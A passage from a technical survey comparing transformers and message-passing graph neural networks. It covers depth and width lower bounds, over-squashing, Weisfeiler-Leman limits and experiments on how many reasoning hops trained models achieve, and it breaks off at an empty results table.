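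A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. Finding one depends on knowing exactly which edges exist, which adjacency rows show directly. Compressing each row to eight numbers reduced the score from 25.2 to 6.3. The spectral advantage on toxicity is less certain because results varied by about three points between training runs.

Yehudai and colleagues compared adjacency rows with edge lists on three other molecular tasks. Rows scored higher on all three. For predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, rows scored 61.9 and edge lists 54.0, where guessing scores 50. The gaps on the other two tasks were under three points, about as large as the variation between runs.

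The table below gives sizes that are enough to solve each problem, where $n$ is the number of vertices and $N$ is the number of tokens. "Ordinary" local computation means feed-forward networks of constant depth and polynomial size.

| Problem | Encoding | Attention layers | Width | Local computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex count, edge count, edge check, degree | one token per vertex and edge | 1 | $O(\log N)$ | ordinary |
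| 2-cycles, degree at most $d$ | adjacency rows | 1 | $O(d \log n)$ | ordinary |
| 2-cycles, any degree | adjacency rows | constant | $O(n)$ | ordinary |
| Walks of $k$ steps | adjacency rows | $O(k)$ | $O(n)$ | ordinary |
| Patterns of $k$ vertices | adjacency rows | constant | $O(n^{2-1/k})$ | ordinary for fixed $k$ |
| One cycle or two | adjacency rows | 2 | $O(n)$ | unrestricted |
| Connectivity, with high probability | adjacency rows | 2 | $n$ times a power of $\log n$ | unrestricted |
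| Connectivity | full spectral features | 1 | constant, if the model keeps only the second eigenvalue | ordinary |
| Eulerian cycle verification | adjacency rows with path fragments | 2 | about $n^2$ | unrestricted |

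## How do transformers compare with graph networks that pass messages along edges?

In most of the constructions so far, any position can attend to any other. Most graph neural networks are more restricted. They are *message-passing networks*, which send information only along the edges of the graph. Each vertex $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, and a layer updates all the vectors at once:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{Update}_\ell\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \{\!\{\,\mathrm{Message}_\ell(h_u^{(\ell)}) : u \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big)$$

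Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The double braces stand for a multiset, which records how often each message occurs but not in what order. Most networks add up or average the messages. Message and Update are usually small feed-forward networks with the same weights at every vertex.

Suppose vertex 0 of the nine-edge path must output a label stored at vertex 9. In a message-passing network, the first layer takes the label to vertex 8, the second takes it to vertex 7, and the ninth takes it to vertex 0. Until then, vertex 0 holds the same vector whatever the label is, so wider vectors don't help. The same reasoning works on any graph. If each vertex's vector after $\ell$ layers depends only on vertices within $\ell$ hops, the next layer adds only its neighbours' vectors, which depend on vertices at most $\ell + 1$ hops away. After $L$ layers, information can therefore have travelled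 at most $L$ hops, as *NearFormer* (2026) notes. The disentangled transformer of Ye and colleagues connects the ends of the nine-edge path in two layers.

A message-passing network needs many layers but little width to carry a single label a long way. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that two numbers per vertex are enough for any distance. One is a flag marking whether the label has arrived, and the other is the label itself. In each layer, every vertex copies both numbers from any neighbour whose flag is set.

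Many networks end with a *readout*, a function that combines the vectors of all vertices into one answer. A readout can get around the one-hop rule. If it can compute anything, one layer is enough for every computable problem, because each vertex's vector can encode its list of neighbours and the readout can reconstruct the graph from these lists. The two-layer transformers that collect a whole graph at one position work the same way. Limits on message passing therefore usually apply to networks without a readout.

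### Depth and width together

Loukas (2019) showed in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* that message-passing networks can compute anything a computer can on connected graphs if the depth is at least the graph's diameter, the width is unlimited, every vertex has a unique identifier and the local functions are powerful enough. He then studied networks of limited width.

His method uses a model of distributed computing called CONGEST, in which a computer sits at each vertex and each edge carries a limited number of bits per round. A layer of width $m$ and precision $p$ sends about $mp$ bits along each edge. If a problem takes $d$ rounds with messages of that size, a message-passing network needs at least $d$ layers to solve it.

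In one of these problems, the input is a connected graph with some edges marked, and every vertex has to output whether the marked edges form a connected subgraph. Messages may travel along all edges, marked or not. For graphs with $n$ vertices and diameter $D$, the worst case requires

$$L = \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{m \log^2 n}} + D\right)$$

The first term can be large even when the diameter is small. The hard graphs, which Atish Das Sarma and colleagues designed in 2012, consist of many long paths side by side and a shallow tree that links them, so any two vertices are about $\log n$ hops apart. Finding the answer requires comparing the marks at the left ends of all the paths with those at the right ends. Information can travel along the paths, which takes many layers, or through the tree, where it must all pass through a few edges near the root.

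Loukas transferred bounds for many other problems in the same way. The table's last column gives these bounds for a million vertices and a width of 128, ignoring constant factors.

| Problem | Bound | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | $Lm = \Omega(n/\log n)$ | 392 |
| Is there a cycle of length $k$, for odd $k \geq 5$? | $Lm = \Omega(n/\log n)$ | 392 |
| Is the marked subgraph connected? | $L\sqrt{m} = \Omega(\sqrt{n}/\log n)$ | 4 |
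| Shortest path, within any constant factor | $L\sqrt{m} = \Omega(\sqrt{n}/\log n)$ | 4 |
| Is there a cycle of length $k$, for even $k \geq 4$? | $Lm = \Omega(\sqrt{n}/\log n)$ | 1 |

The bound for odd cycles comes from how little information the messages can carry, not from distance. Every vertex in a five-vertex cycle is within two hops of the others, but a vertex may have too many second neighbours to receive all their names in a few narrow messages. For connectivity, however, the bound is weak at realistic sizes.

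Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky restated the connectivity bound to compare it with transformers. For a graph with $N$ edges, a message-passing network needs

$$L\sqrt{m} = \tilde{\Omega}(N^{1/4})$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. (A graph with $n$ vertices has fewer than $n^2$ edges, so $\sqrt{n}$ is always greater than $N^{1/4}$.) A transformer can first discard the unmarked edges and then run the log-depth connectivity algorithm, with width $N^\varepsilon$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. At the same width, message passing needs about $N^{1/4 - \varepsilon/2}$ layers. Neither half of this comparison depends on a conjecture, whereas the proof that transformers themselves need logarithmic depth does.

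Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky attribute the gap to a transformer's ability to "rewire" the graph in each layer. In pointer doubling, a vertex that has learned the name of its fourth successor can attend to it directly in the next layer, even though no edge joins them. A message-passing network has to use the same edges in every layer. Those fixed edges also make the lower bound possible, because one can identify a few edges that all the information must cross. Full attention has no such bottleneck, since every position has its own direct link to every other. The comparison is based on layers and width and does not include the amount of computation.

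### Over-squashing

Even when a graph network has enough layers for messages to reach a vertex, they may carry more information than the vertex can store. If every vertex has $k$ neighbours, up to about $k^\ell$ vertices can influence a vertex after $\ell$ layers (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). With ten neighbours and six layers, information from up to about a million vertices has to fit into one fixed-length vector. Alon and Yahav named this problem *over-squashing* in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020). They distinguish it from *under-reaching*, in which a network has too few layers for the information to arrive.

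They tested it on binary trees of depth $r$. Each of the $2^r$ leaves has a number and a label, and the root must output the label of the leaf whose number matches its own. Messages travel only towards the root, so the information from all the leaves has to pass through one vector of $m$ numbers with 32 bits each. Counting the possible arrangements of labels gives

$$2^{32m} > \frac{(2^r)!}{2^{\,2^r - 1}}$$

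The denominator is there because swapping two sibling subtrees makes no difference. At width 32, the formula rules out trees deeper than 7, but trained networks failed earlier. Of the four types that Alon and Yahav tried at this width, two could not fit even their training data at depth 4, and none could at depth 5. At width 512, the formula allows depth 10, but the networks reached at most 7.

Alon and Yahav also looked for over-squashing in networks that other researchers had tuned to predict properties of small molecules. In the last layer only, they let every atom exchange messages with every other atom. This added no weights, yet it reduced the error by 42 percent on average. Under-reaching can't explain much of the improvement, since most of the networks already had enough layers to cross at least 90 percent of the molecules, and increasing the depth to ten layers didn't help. Doubling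 the width reduced the error by only 5.5 percent. But when all the layers connected every pair of atoms, the error was 1,500 percent higher than in the original networks, because the model no longer had any information about which atoms were bonded.

### Rewiring and virtual nodes

*Rewiring* means changing the edges along which messages travel. *S³GNN* (2026) distinguishes methods that add shortcuts between vertices a few hops apart from methods that add edges to improve some measure of the whole graph's connectivity. It also counts graph transformers as implicit rewiring, since denser connections are a by-product of their design.

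Researchers often choose where to add edges by measuring how much a small change in one vertex's initial vector affects another vertex's final vector. According to the survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), over-squashing means that this effect shrinks rapidly with distance, and it gets worse when only a few paths join two regions. *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021) traces the problem to edges with negative curvature, which are roughly those that join two neighbourhoods with few other links between them.

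Another remedy is a *virtual node*, an extra vertex with an edge to every other vertex. Any two vertices are at most two hops apart, as *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (2024) notes, so the ends of the nine-edge path could exchange a label in two layers instead of nine. *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer* (2023) proves that a network with a virtual node can approximate an attention layer in a constant number of layers. The construction needs a width on the order of $n^d$, where $d is the length of each vertex's original vector. For 100 vertices and $d = 3$, that is about a million numbers per vertex.

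The weakness of a virtual node is that everything has to pass through its one vector. Mishayev and colleagues demonstrate this with $n$ sources and $n$ targets that are all joined to one central vertex and to nothing else. Each source has an identifier and a label, and each target must output the label of the source with the same identifier. The distance is only two hops, but the labels can be arranged in $n!$ ways and the central vertex has to pass on the whole arrangement. If it holds $m_t$ numbers of $p$ bits after layer $t$, then

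$$\sum_t m_t \;\geq\; \frac{n}{2p} \log_2 \frac{n}{2}$$

For a million sources at 16-bit precision, that is about 590,000 numbers. Adding more central vertices doesn't help, because they all have the same neighbours and so always hold identical vectors. A virtual node doesn't help either, because it would be another of these central vertices.

For a transformer, the task is a dictionary lookup, in which each target attends to the source that has the same identifier. Mishayev and colleagues trained a transformer that solved the task perfectly with up to 200 sources, while most message-passing networks got worse as $n$ grew. One standard type still failed at larger sizes even with a virtual node. But with 200 sources, the formula requires only about 21 numbers at 32-bit precision, far fewer than the 256 or 1,024 that these networks had. The networks failed because they were hard to train, and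 the proven limit matters only on much larger graphs.

Researchers disagree about how much over-squashing matters in practice. *Position* (2026) questions its relevance and reports experiments in which reducing it did not consistently improve accuracy. Mishayev and colleagues also report that better-tuned message-passing networks have closed part of the gap to transformers on a benchmark designed to require long-range information. One possible reason is that ordinary datasets contain enough short-range clues to make distant information unnecessary.

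### Which graphs a network can tell apart

Message passing has another limitation that no amount of depth or width removes. It comes from the *Weisfeiler-Leman test*, an old method for checking whether two graphs differ. All vertices start with the same colour, and each round gives every vertex a new one:

$$\chi^{(\ell+1)}(v) = \mathrm{Hash}\Big(\chi^{(\ell)}(v),\ \{\!\{\,\chi^{(\ell)}(u) : u \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big)$$

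The hash function assigns different colours to different inputs. If two graphs end up with different numbers of vertices of some colour, they are different graphs. The rule has the same form as a message-passing layer, so a network whose vertices all start with the same vector cannot distinguish two vertices that have the same colour. Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved this in 2018 and showed that suitably built networks can distinguish any two graphs that the colouring test can.

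The colour refinement test can't tell a cycle of six vertices from two separate triangles. Every vertex starts with the same colour and has two neighbours of that colour, so the vertices always match. The same is true of one cycle of 1,000 vertices and two cycles of 500. A message-passing network without vertex identifiers therefore can't solve the cycle problem at any depth. It fails because of symmetry, whereas transformers are thought to need logarithmic depth for this problem because of the distance involved.

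Matching the test can also take many layers. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, proved that a single network that carries out one round exactly on every graph needs

$$L = \Omega\!\left(D + \frac{|E|}{mp}\right)$$

layers in the worst case, where $|E|$ is the number of edges. Each vertex only has to look at its neighbours, but two distant vertices must get the same new colour if their surroundings match and different colours if they don't. With a limited set of colours, this takes coordination across the whole graph. If a small chance of error is acceptable and there are enough colours, a random hash function avoids the problem, and one layer with messages of about $\log n$ bits is enough.

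### What attention adds without positional encodings

A *positional encoding*, such as the spectral features described earlier, gives each vertex information about its place in the graph. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies what graph transformers can compute without positional encodings. A pure graph transformer then receives only an unordered collection of labelled vertices, so it can't determine whether a vertex has a neighbour, which a message-passing network can compute in one layer.

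They also studied *GPS-networks*, which combine message passing and full attention in each layer. Message passing alone can express statements such as "this vertex has at least five neighbours labelled red", and can nest them, a language logicians call graded modal logic. With exact real numbers, attention adds only statements of the form "the graph contains a vertex such that…". This result covers the properties that first-order logic can define.

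Attention adds so little because it computes averages. Suppose we add a disconnected copy of a graph to the input. For every vertex, both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula double, so its vector stays the same in every layer. The network therefore can't distinguish five red vertices from ten, although it can compute whether there are more red vertices than blue ones. It also can't distinguish a connected graph from two separate copies of it, so no number of layers is enough to decide connectivity.

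With floating-point numbers, the network can count vertices but can no longer compare proportions. Ahvonen and colleagues proved that GPS-networks then have exactly the same expressive power as message-passing networks that also combine the vectors of all vertices in each layer. Neither kind of network can tell a six-cycle from two triangles, because both graphs have six vertices, each with two neighbors.

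These results allow any fixed number of layers, so they don't conflict with the gap in depth described above. They show how much the transformer constructions rely on their input format. An edge list names its vertices, and an adjacency row shows exactly which vertices are neighbours. Spectral features would also separate the six-cycle from the triangles, because they reveal the number of connected components. Loukas's bounds hold even when message-passing networks have vertex identifiers, so identifiers don't explain the transformers' advantage in depth.

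### Attention masked to edges

A transformer becomes a message-passing network if a mask limits its attention to the edges of the graph:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_{ij} & \text{if } i = j \text{ or an edge joins } i \text{ and } j \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, position $i$ receives nothing from vertices that aren't its neighbours. The softmax then only weights the neighbours' messages. Following a chain of $k$ hops therefore takes at least $k$ layers, however wide the model is.

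*What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that any transformer needs $\Omega(k)$ layers to decide $k$-hop reachability when $k$ grows with the input, "even under global attention". The paper presents this as a theorem, and also tests a masked transformer called RASA on knowledge graphs, which store facts as edges of different types.

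The proof doesn't establish that the depth must be proportional to $k$. It assumes that connectivity lies outside TC0 and infers that the depth must be more than constant, but a depth of $\log k$ would also meet that condition. The assumption is unproved, and in the paper's appendix connectivity is only "not known" to lie in TC0. The reduction also runs in the wrong direction, because turning $k$-hop reachability into connectivity shows that reachability is no harder than connectivity. This error is easy to fix by giving every vertex an edge to itself and setting $k = n - 1$, which makes $k$-hop reachability the same as ordinary directed reachability. The repaired argument shows that no fixed number of layers is enough if TC0 differs from NL, which the circuit results already implied.

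The paper also argues intuitively that attention averages vectors and can't join two paths within a layer, so each layer adds one hop. This argument doesn't account for pointer doubling, in which all vertices extend their own stretches of the chain at the same time. A mask that let each vertex attend only to its neighbours would make doubling impossible.

Known constructions for full attention contradict the theorem directly. The table gives the number of layers for a chain of 1,000 hops:

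| Model | Layers |
|---|---|
| Attention masked to edges | at least 1,000 |
| Pointer doubling, one arrow per position | 11 |
| Ma and Sojoudi, directed graphs with branches | 13 |

Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs a width that grows with the graph, but the theorem is stated for any width. Merrill and Sabharwal also use repeated squaring to decide directed reachability in logarithmic depth, with constant width and blank tokens.

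Petersen and colleagues interpret their experiments as support for the one-hop argument. On three-hop questions about films, a three-layer transformer answered 85.4 percent correctly with the mask and 12.9 percent without it. But the plain transformer received no information about the edges, apart from how many each vertex had. It also got only 39.8 percent of one-hop questions right, although three layers are more than enough for those. A version that replaced the mask with a learned bias, added to the attention scores along edges, also reached 12.9 percent. A large enough bias would work almost like a mask, so that model probably failed because of its training.

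A more informative comparison is with Graphormer, a transformer that uses full attention but adjusts its attention scores according to the shortest-path distance between vertices. It answered 93.3 percent of the three-hop questions correctly, slightly more than the complete RASA model's 92.6 percent. The experiments therefore support giving a transformer the graph's structure in a form it can easily use, but they don't show that attention has to follow the edges.

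### Where message passing has the advantage

Message passing takes much less computation than full attention on sparse graphs. On a road network with a million junctions and 1.5 million road segments, each layer of message passing sends three million messages, one in each direction along every segment, while a layer of full attention compares $10^{12}$ pairs of junctions. Even 1,000 layers of message passing would send only three billion messages, although the layers would have to run one after another. A mask saves computation only if the software skips the masked pairs. RASA's software doesn't, and RASA took 49 milliseconds per query, compared with 7.9 for the plain transformer and 22.5 for a message-passing network.

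Local questions also suit message passing. The network can compute a vertex's degree by having each neighbour send the number 1 and adding up the messages. This takes one layer and one number per vertex, while the transformer construction described earlier needs a special code for every vertex. On the one-hop film questions, a message-passing network with separate weights for each type of edge scored 97.9 percent, ahead of Graphormer's 94.4 percent. It also led on two-hop questions, 85.9 percent to 74.8 percent, but fell slightly behind on three-hop questions. This is only one dataset, but the pattern fits the idea that message passing is best suited to short distances.

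The third advantage is symmetry. Vertex names usually carry no meaning, so renaming the vertices shouldn't change the answer. A message-passing network without identifiers guarantees this, because it treats the neighbours as an unordered multiset. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that adjacency rows lack this property, since renaming the vertices also reorders the numbers within each row. A transformer that reads such rows has to learn from examples that up to 120 different inputs describe the same five-vertex graph, and for 20 vertices there can be more than $10^{18}$.

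Identifiers remove the Weisfeiler-Leman limit on message-passing networks, but these networks too may come to depend on particular identifiers. Loukas found that a network could learn to detect four-vertex cycles when each vertex kept the same identifier in every graph, but it failed to generalize to new graphs when he randomly reassigned the identifiers for each graph.

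## Do trained transformers reach the depth limits that theory allows?

A few small transformers have reached the proved limits almost exactly. In the k-hop experiment, each added layer doubled the number of hops the model could follow. Ye and colleagues' two-layer model was reliable up to 9 hops, and their three-layer model up to 27. Most other trained models fall far short of what their depth allows, and the training examples usually matter more than the number of layers.

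### High scores on small random graphs

In 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues tested transformers on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about random graphs with 5 to 20 vertices. Their 60-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch, did better than much larger language models that were only prompted. The best message-passing graph network beat the transformer on vertex degrees and shortest paths when both had 1,000 training examples, but the transformer was well ahead on shortest paths with 100,000.

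These results say little about depth, because random graphs of this size mostly have short paths and many of them are connected.

Ye and colleagues showed how misleading such scores can be. They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, the models classified every pair of vertices correctly in almost every graph. But they got almost no graph entirely right when the test graphs consisted of two separate ten-vertex paths or two separate ten-vertex cliques. Each path has nine edges, which is within the $3^2$ hops that two layers can handle. In a clique every pair of vertices shares an edge, so distance can't explain that failure either. Neither extra layers nor an extensive search over training settings helped.

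### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

The disentangled transformer makes it possible to see what the models learned instead. A layer of this model computes its attention scores as $h W h^{\top}$, where each row of $h$ describes one vertex. Ye and colleagues proved that a model with nonnegative weights treats all vertex names alike in every layer exactly when each weight matrix has the form

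$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of ones. The symbol $\otimes$ means that $W$ consists of $n \times n$ blocks, each a multiple of $I$ plus a multiple of $J$. The small matrices $P$ and $Q$ contain these multiples. Models trained without this constraint ended up close to this form.

The two parts do very different things. In the first layer, the block that compares one adjacency row with another contributes

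$$p\,A I A^{\top} + q\,A J A^{\top} = p\,A^2 + q\,d\,d^{\top}$$

to the scores, where $d$ is the list of vertex degrees. An entry of $A^2$ is positive only if the two vertices are at most two hops apart, so this part is the start of the matrix-powering algorithm. The entry of $d\,d^{\top}$ for vertices $i$ and $j$ is $d_i d_j$, which is positive for every pair. In the graph with two cliques, every vertex has degree 10, counting its self-loop. Every pair therefore gets a product of 100, including pairs in different cliques.

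On random graphs this shortcut often works, because vertices with many edges tend to belong to the same large component.

### What training rewards

To analyse training, Ye and colleagues turned each nonnegative score $z$ into a probability of connection, $1 - e^{-\alpha z}$, with a constant $\alpha > 0$. Differentiating the usual cross-entropy loss gives the force with which training pushes on a score:

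$$\text{connected pair: } \frac{\alpha}{e^{\alpha z} - 1} \text{ upwards}, \qquad \text{disconnected pair: } \alpha \text{ downwards}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a connected pair with a score of 5 pushes upwards with a force of 0.007, while one with a score of 0.1 pushes upwards with a force of 9.5. A disconnected pair always pushes downwards with a force of 1.

The algorithmic part of the weights can't give a positive score to a connected pair more than $3^L$ hops apart, however large that part grows. The gradient from such a pair therefore stays large, and it strengthens the degree shortcut, which is the only part that can raise the pair's score. If all connected pairs are within $3^L$ hops, the algorithmic part soon gives them high scores and their gradient fades. The gradient from disconnected pairs then weakens the shortcut, because only the shortcut gives positive scores to vertices in separate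 components.

The theorem makes this precise for gradient descent with a small penalty on large weights. Training converges to points where no small permitted change reduces the loss to first order. If the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones, then $Q = 0$ at every such point, so the shortcut disappears. The proof assumes nonnegative weights with the symmetric form above, and it does not cover ordinary transformers. (Ma and Sojoudi proved a learning result for a different task, depth-first search with two layers.)

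In a one-layer model trained on graphs with eight vertices, both parts grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the shortcut shrank but did not vanish.

### Choosing the training graphs

A natural remedy is to remove graphs with diameter above $3^L$ from the training data. In the one-layer model, this raised the algorithmic part's share of the weights, measured by squared size, to nearly 100 percent. After training only on graphs of diameter at most 9, the ordinary two-layer transformer generalized to the separate paths. It also did better on the separate cliques, where distance had not been the problem.

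Limiting the training graphs to too small a diameter also hurts. One layer can handle three hops, and models trained on graphs of diameter at most 2 failed to generalize to longer paths. Models trained on diameters up to 4 struggled even on short paths. A limit of 3 gave the best overall results. A few graphs with too large a diameter did no harm, as long as the algorithmic part still made up more than about 90 percent of the weights.

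This method requires knowing the model's limit and the distances in the data. A program can easily compute the diameter of a generated graph, but ordinary text has no comparable label.

### Sets of reachable vertices

The training distribution matters similarly in directed path finding. Saparov and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and asked for the next vertex on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

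Problems on ordinary random graphs rarely need a lookahead above 2, and they become exponentially rarer as the lookahead grows. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these problems had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some problems with that lookahead. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs so that all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple cues didn't help. Trained on these graphs, the same architecture solved nearly every test problem, on graphs with up to 41 vertices.

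To find out how, they changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then traced which facts about the input each important attention step used. In nearly all the problems they examined, the model kept a set of reachable vertices at each vertex and merged these sets layer by layer, as in the earlier doubling constructions. If the first layer joins the two ends of each edge, five further layers of doubling cover 32 steps, more than the task required.

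The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not force them to double the size of the sets with each merge. This probably explains why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved 13 and 14 but nothing beyond that. It had learned to merge sets, but not in a way that makes full use of its depth.

Larger graphs were a more serious problem. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, using 236 million examples per run. The fraction that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the amount of training needed to find the correct solution had no clear relation to model size. Writing the edges as English sentences gave similar results, as did using a causal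 mask with the position encoding common in current language models.

### Easy examples before hard ones

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found much lower limits on star-shaped graphs, which have several equally long branches leaving a central vertex. The model receives the end of one branch and must output that branch's first vertex. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

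A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned this for branches of three steps but failed at four. Adding layers, heads or width did not raise the three-step limit. Eight layers are enough for 127 steps under the propagation rules of Tian and colleagues, whatever the order of the edges.

The training data explains much of the difference from Saparov's results. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave no credit for partial progress. A model that traces three steps of a four-step branch still has to guess, so training does little to strengthen those three steps. Saparov's training problems included every lookahead from easy to hard, so a model could extend what it had learned one step at a time.

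Pretrained language models did only slightly better:

| Model | Longest branch, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt, reasoning off | 7 |

These numbers come from a lenient test, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Language models fine-tuned directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But some that had learned five-step problems could then handle up to eight steps without further training. So these models could carry out an eight-step search in one pass, but they did not learn to do it from eight-step problems alone.

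### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learn. Each theory divides tasks into easy and hard ones. AC0, TC0 and massively parallel computation (MPC) appear in the earlier theorems. A task is easy under MPC if a constant number of rounds is enough. The *star-free* languages, a subset of AC0, can describe the order of symbols in a text but can't check, for example, whether its length is even.

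*C-RASP* is a small programming language that one can translate directly into transformers. Information moves between positions only through counts of the form

$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \leq i : B(j)\,\}$$

where $B(j)$ is a yes-or-no property of position $j$. A C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far. It can't choose where to look based on what it has read, since a count treats all earlier positions alike.

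*BAPO*, short for bounded attention prefix oracle, splits the input in two at any point. The computation on the second part must produce the answer using only a fixed number of bits that summarize the first part and a fixed number of tokens that it selects from the first part. Looking up one item in a list is easy under this theory, but deciding whether most bits are 1 is hard because the count no longer fits in the summary once the input is long enough.

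*Sensitivity* concerns learning instead of what a transformer can compute. It asks how many single-bit changes would alter the answer on an average input:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\,\big]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the value is $n$. For majority it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$ count as hard, because the weights that compute them lie in narrow valleys of the loss that training rarely finds.

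The 19 tasks included parity, majority, looking up list items, binary addition, bracket matching, one to three hops of the k-hop task, and three graph problems. Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **Same size.** Four-layer transformers trained on up to 65,536 examples of one input size. A task counted as easy if any of five runs passed at size 256.
- **Longer inputs.** Models trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
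- **Language models.** Five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off and inputs up to size 128.

On most tasks, the pass mark was 90 percent after correcting for guessing. The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. For comparison, the last row gives the count for a rule that classifies every task as hard, which is easy to compute from the published outcomes.

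| Theory | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Everything is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP was the best general predictor for small trained transformers. But for language models, no theory did better than labeling every task hard, since the models passed only two kinds of task. TC0 and MPC did poorly because they describe what transformers might compute with ideal weights, and almost every task is easy by their standards.

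C-RASP also failed on an important case, predicting that even one hop of the k-hop task is hard. Small transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalized to eight times the training length. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this gap between transformers and C-RASP is real. One softmax head of width $m + 2$ can do a lookup among $2^m$ items, while a C-RASP program needs on the order of $2^m/m$ counts. For a million items, that is a width of 22 against about 52,000 counts.

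### Reachability on eight vertices

The six theories that apply to directed and undirected reachability all predict failure, though the predictions from TC0, C-RASP and MPC depend on unproved conjectures. The models failed in all three experiments. But the small transformers failed even on graphs with eight vertices and eight edges, where the theorems about growing graphs don't apply, and this weakens the evidence for a depth limit.

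A control task suggests a different cause. The same transformers also failed to learn whether a given edge is in the list, which doesn't require following a chain of edges. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the edges and gave the model a training label for every edge, indicating whether it was the one in question. The model then passed at every size except 128, where it reached 87 percent. A single yes-or-no answer apparently gave the model too little to learn from, and the same may be true of reachability.

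The language model results are more informative. At least one model could check for an edge in a graph with 128 vertices, but none passed the reachability test at that size. The models therefore probably struggle to combine edges, though these results don't show whether the limit comes from the number of layers or from training.

The small models also did much worse on multiple hops than four layers allow. They learned two hops only for inputs of eight tokens, and never learned three. In the earlier k-hop experiment, a four-layer model learned four hops on 100 tokens. That model trained for about fifty times as many steps, on a mixture of hop counts that included easy ones.

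### Facts stored in the weights

Language models often have to combine facts from their training data rather than edges given in the prompt. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations. The models were then trained to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out intermediate steps.

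They could learn up to four hops, but the amount of data grew steeply:

| Hops | Training questions needed | With easier questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column leaves out the easier questions. Even with a million four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3 percent. The number of possible combinations of relations explains most of the growth in the number of questions needed. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations and varied only the last two, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. Mixing easier questions in from the start helped much less than presenting them first.

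Swapping in vectors from other questions showed the order of the lookups. The first person's identity mattered mainly in the first layer, the second person's in layers two and three, and so on. Pointer doubling is hard to use here because "Jennifer" comes at the end of the question, so earlier positions would have to compute an answer for every possible person in advance.

Yao and colleagues also give a theorem that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops $k$:

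$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The bound assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in question. For a model with GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, at 16-bit precision, its denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore places no meaningful constraint on chains of four hops, and the evidence for layer-by-layer lookup comes from the experiments.

### How many hops language models manage in one pass

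Models trained on ordinary text have seen natural facts in many contexts, which seems to help them combine those facts with others. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts after fine-tuning on them, but could when one of the two was natural.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested only natural facts. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age when he died. The model has to get from Pushkin to 37, then to Nebraska, then to the goldenrod. Guessing the most common answer scores below 5 percent. Some tests added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

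| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
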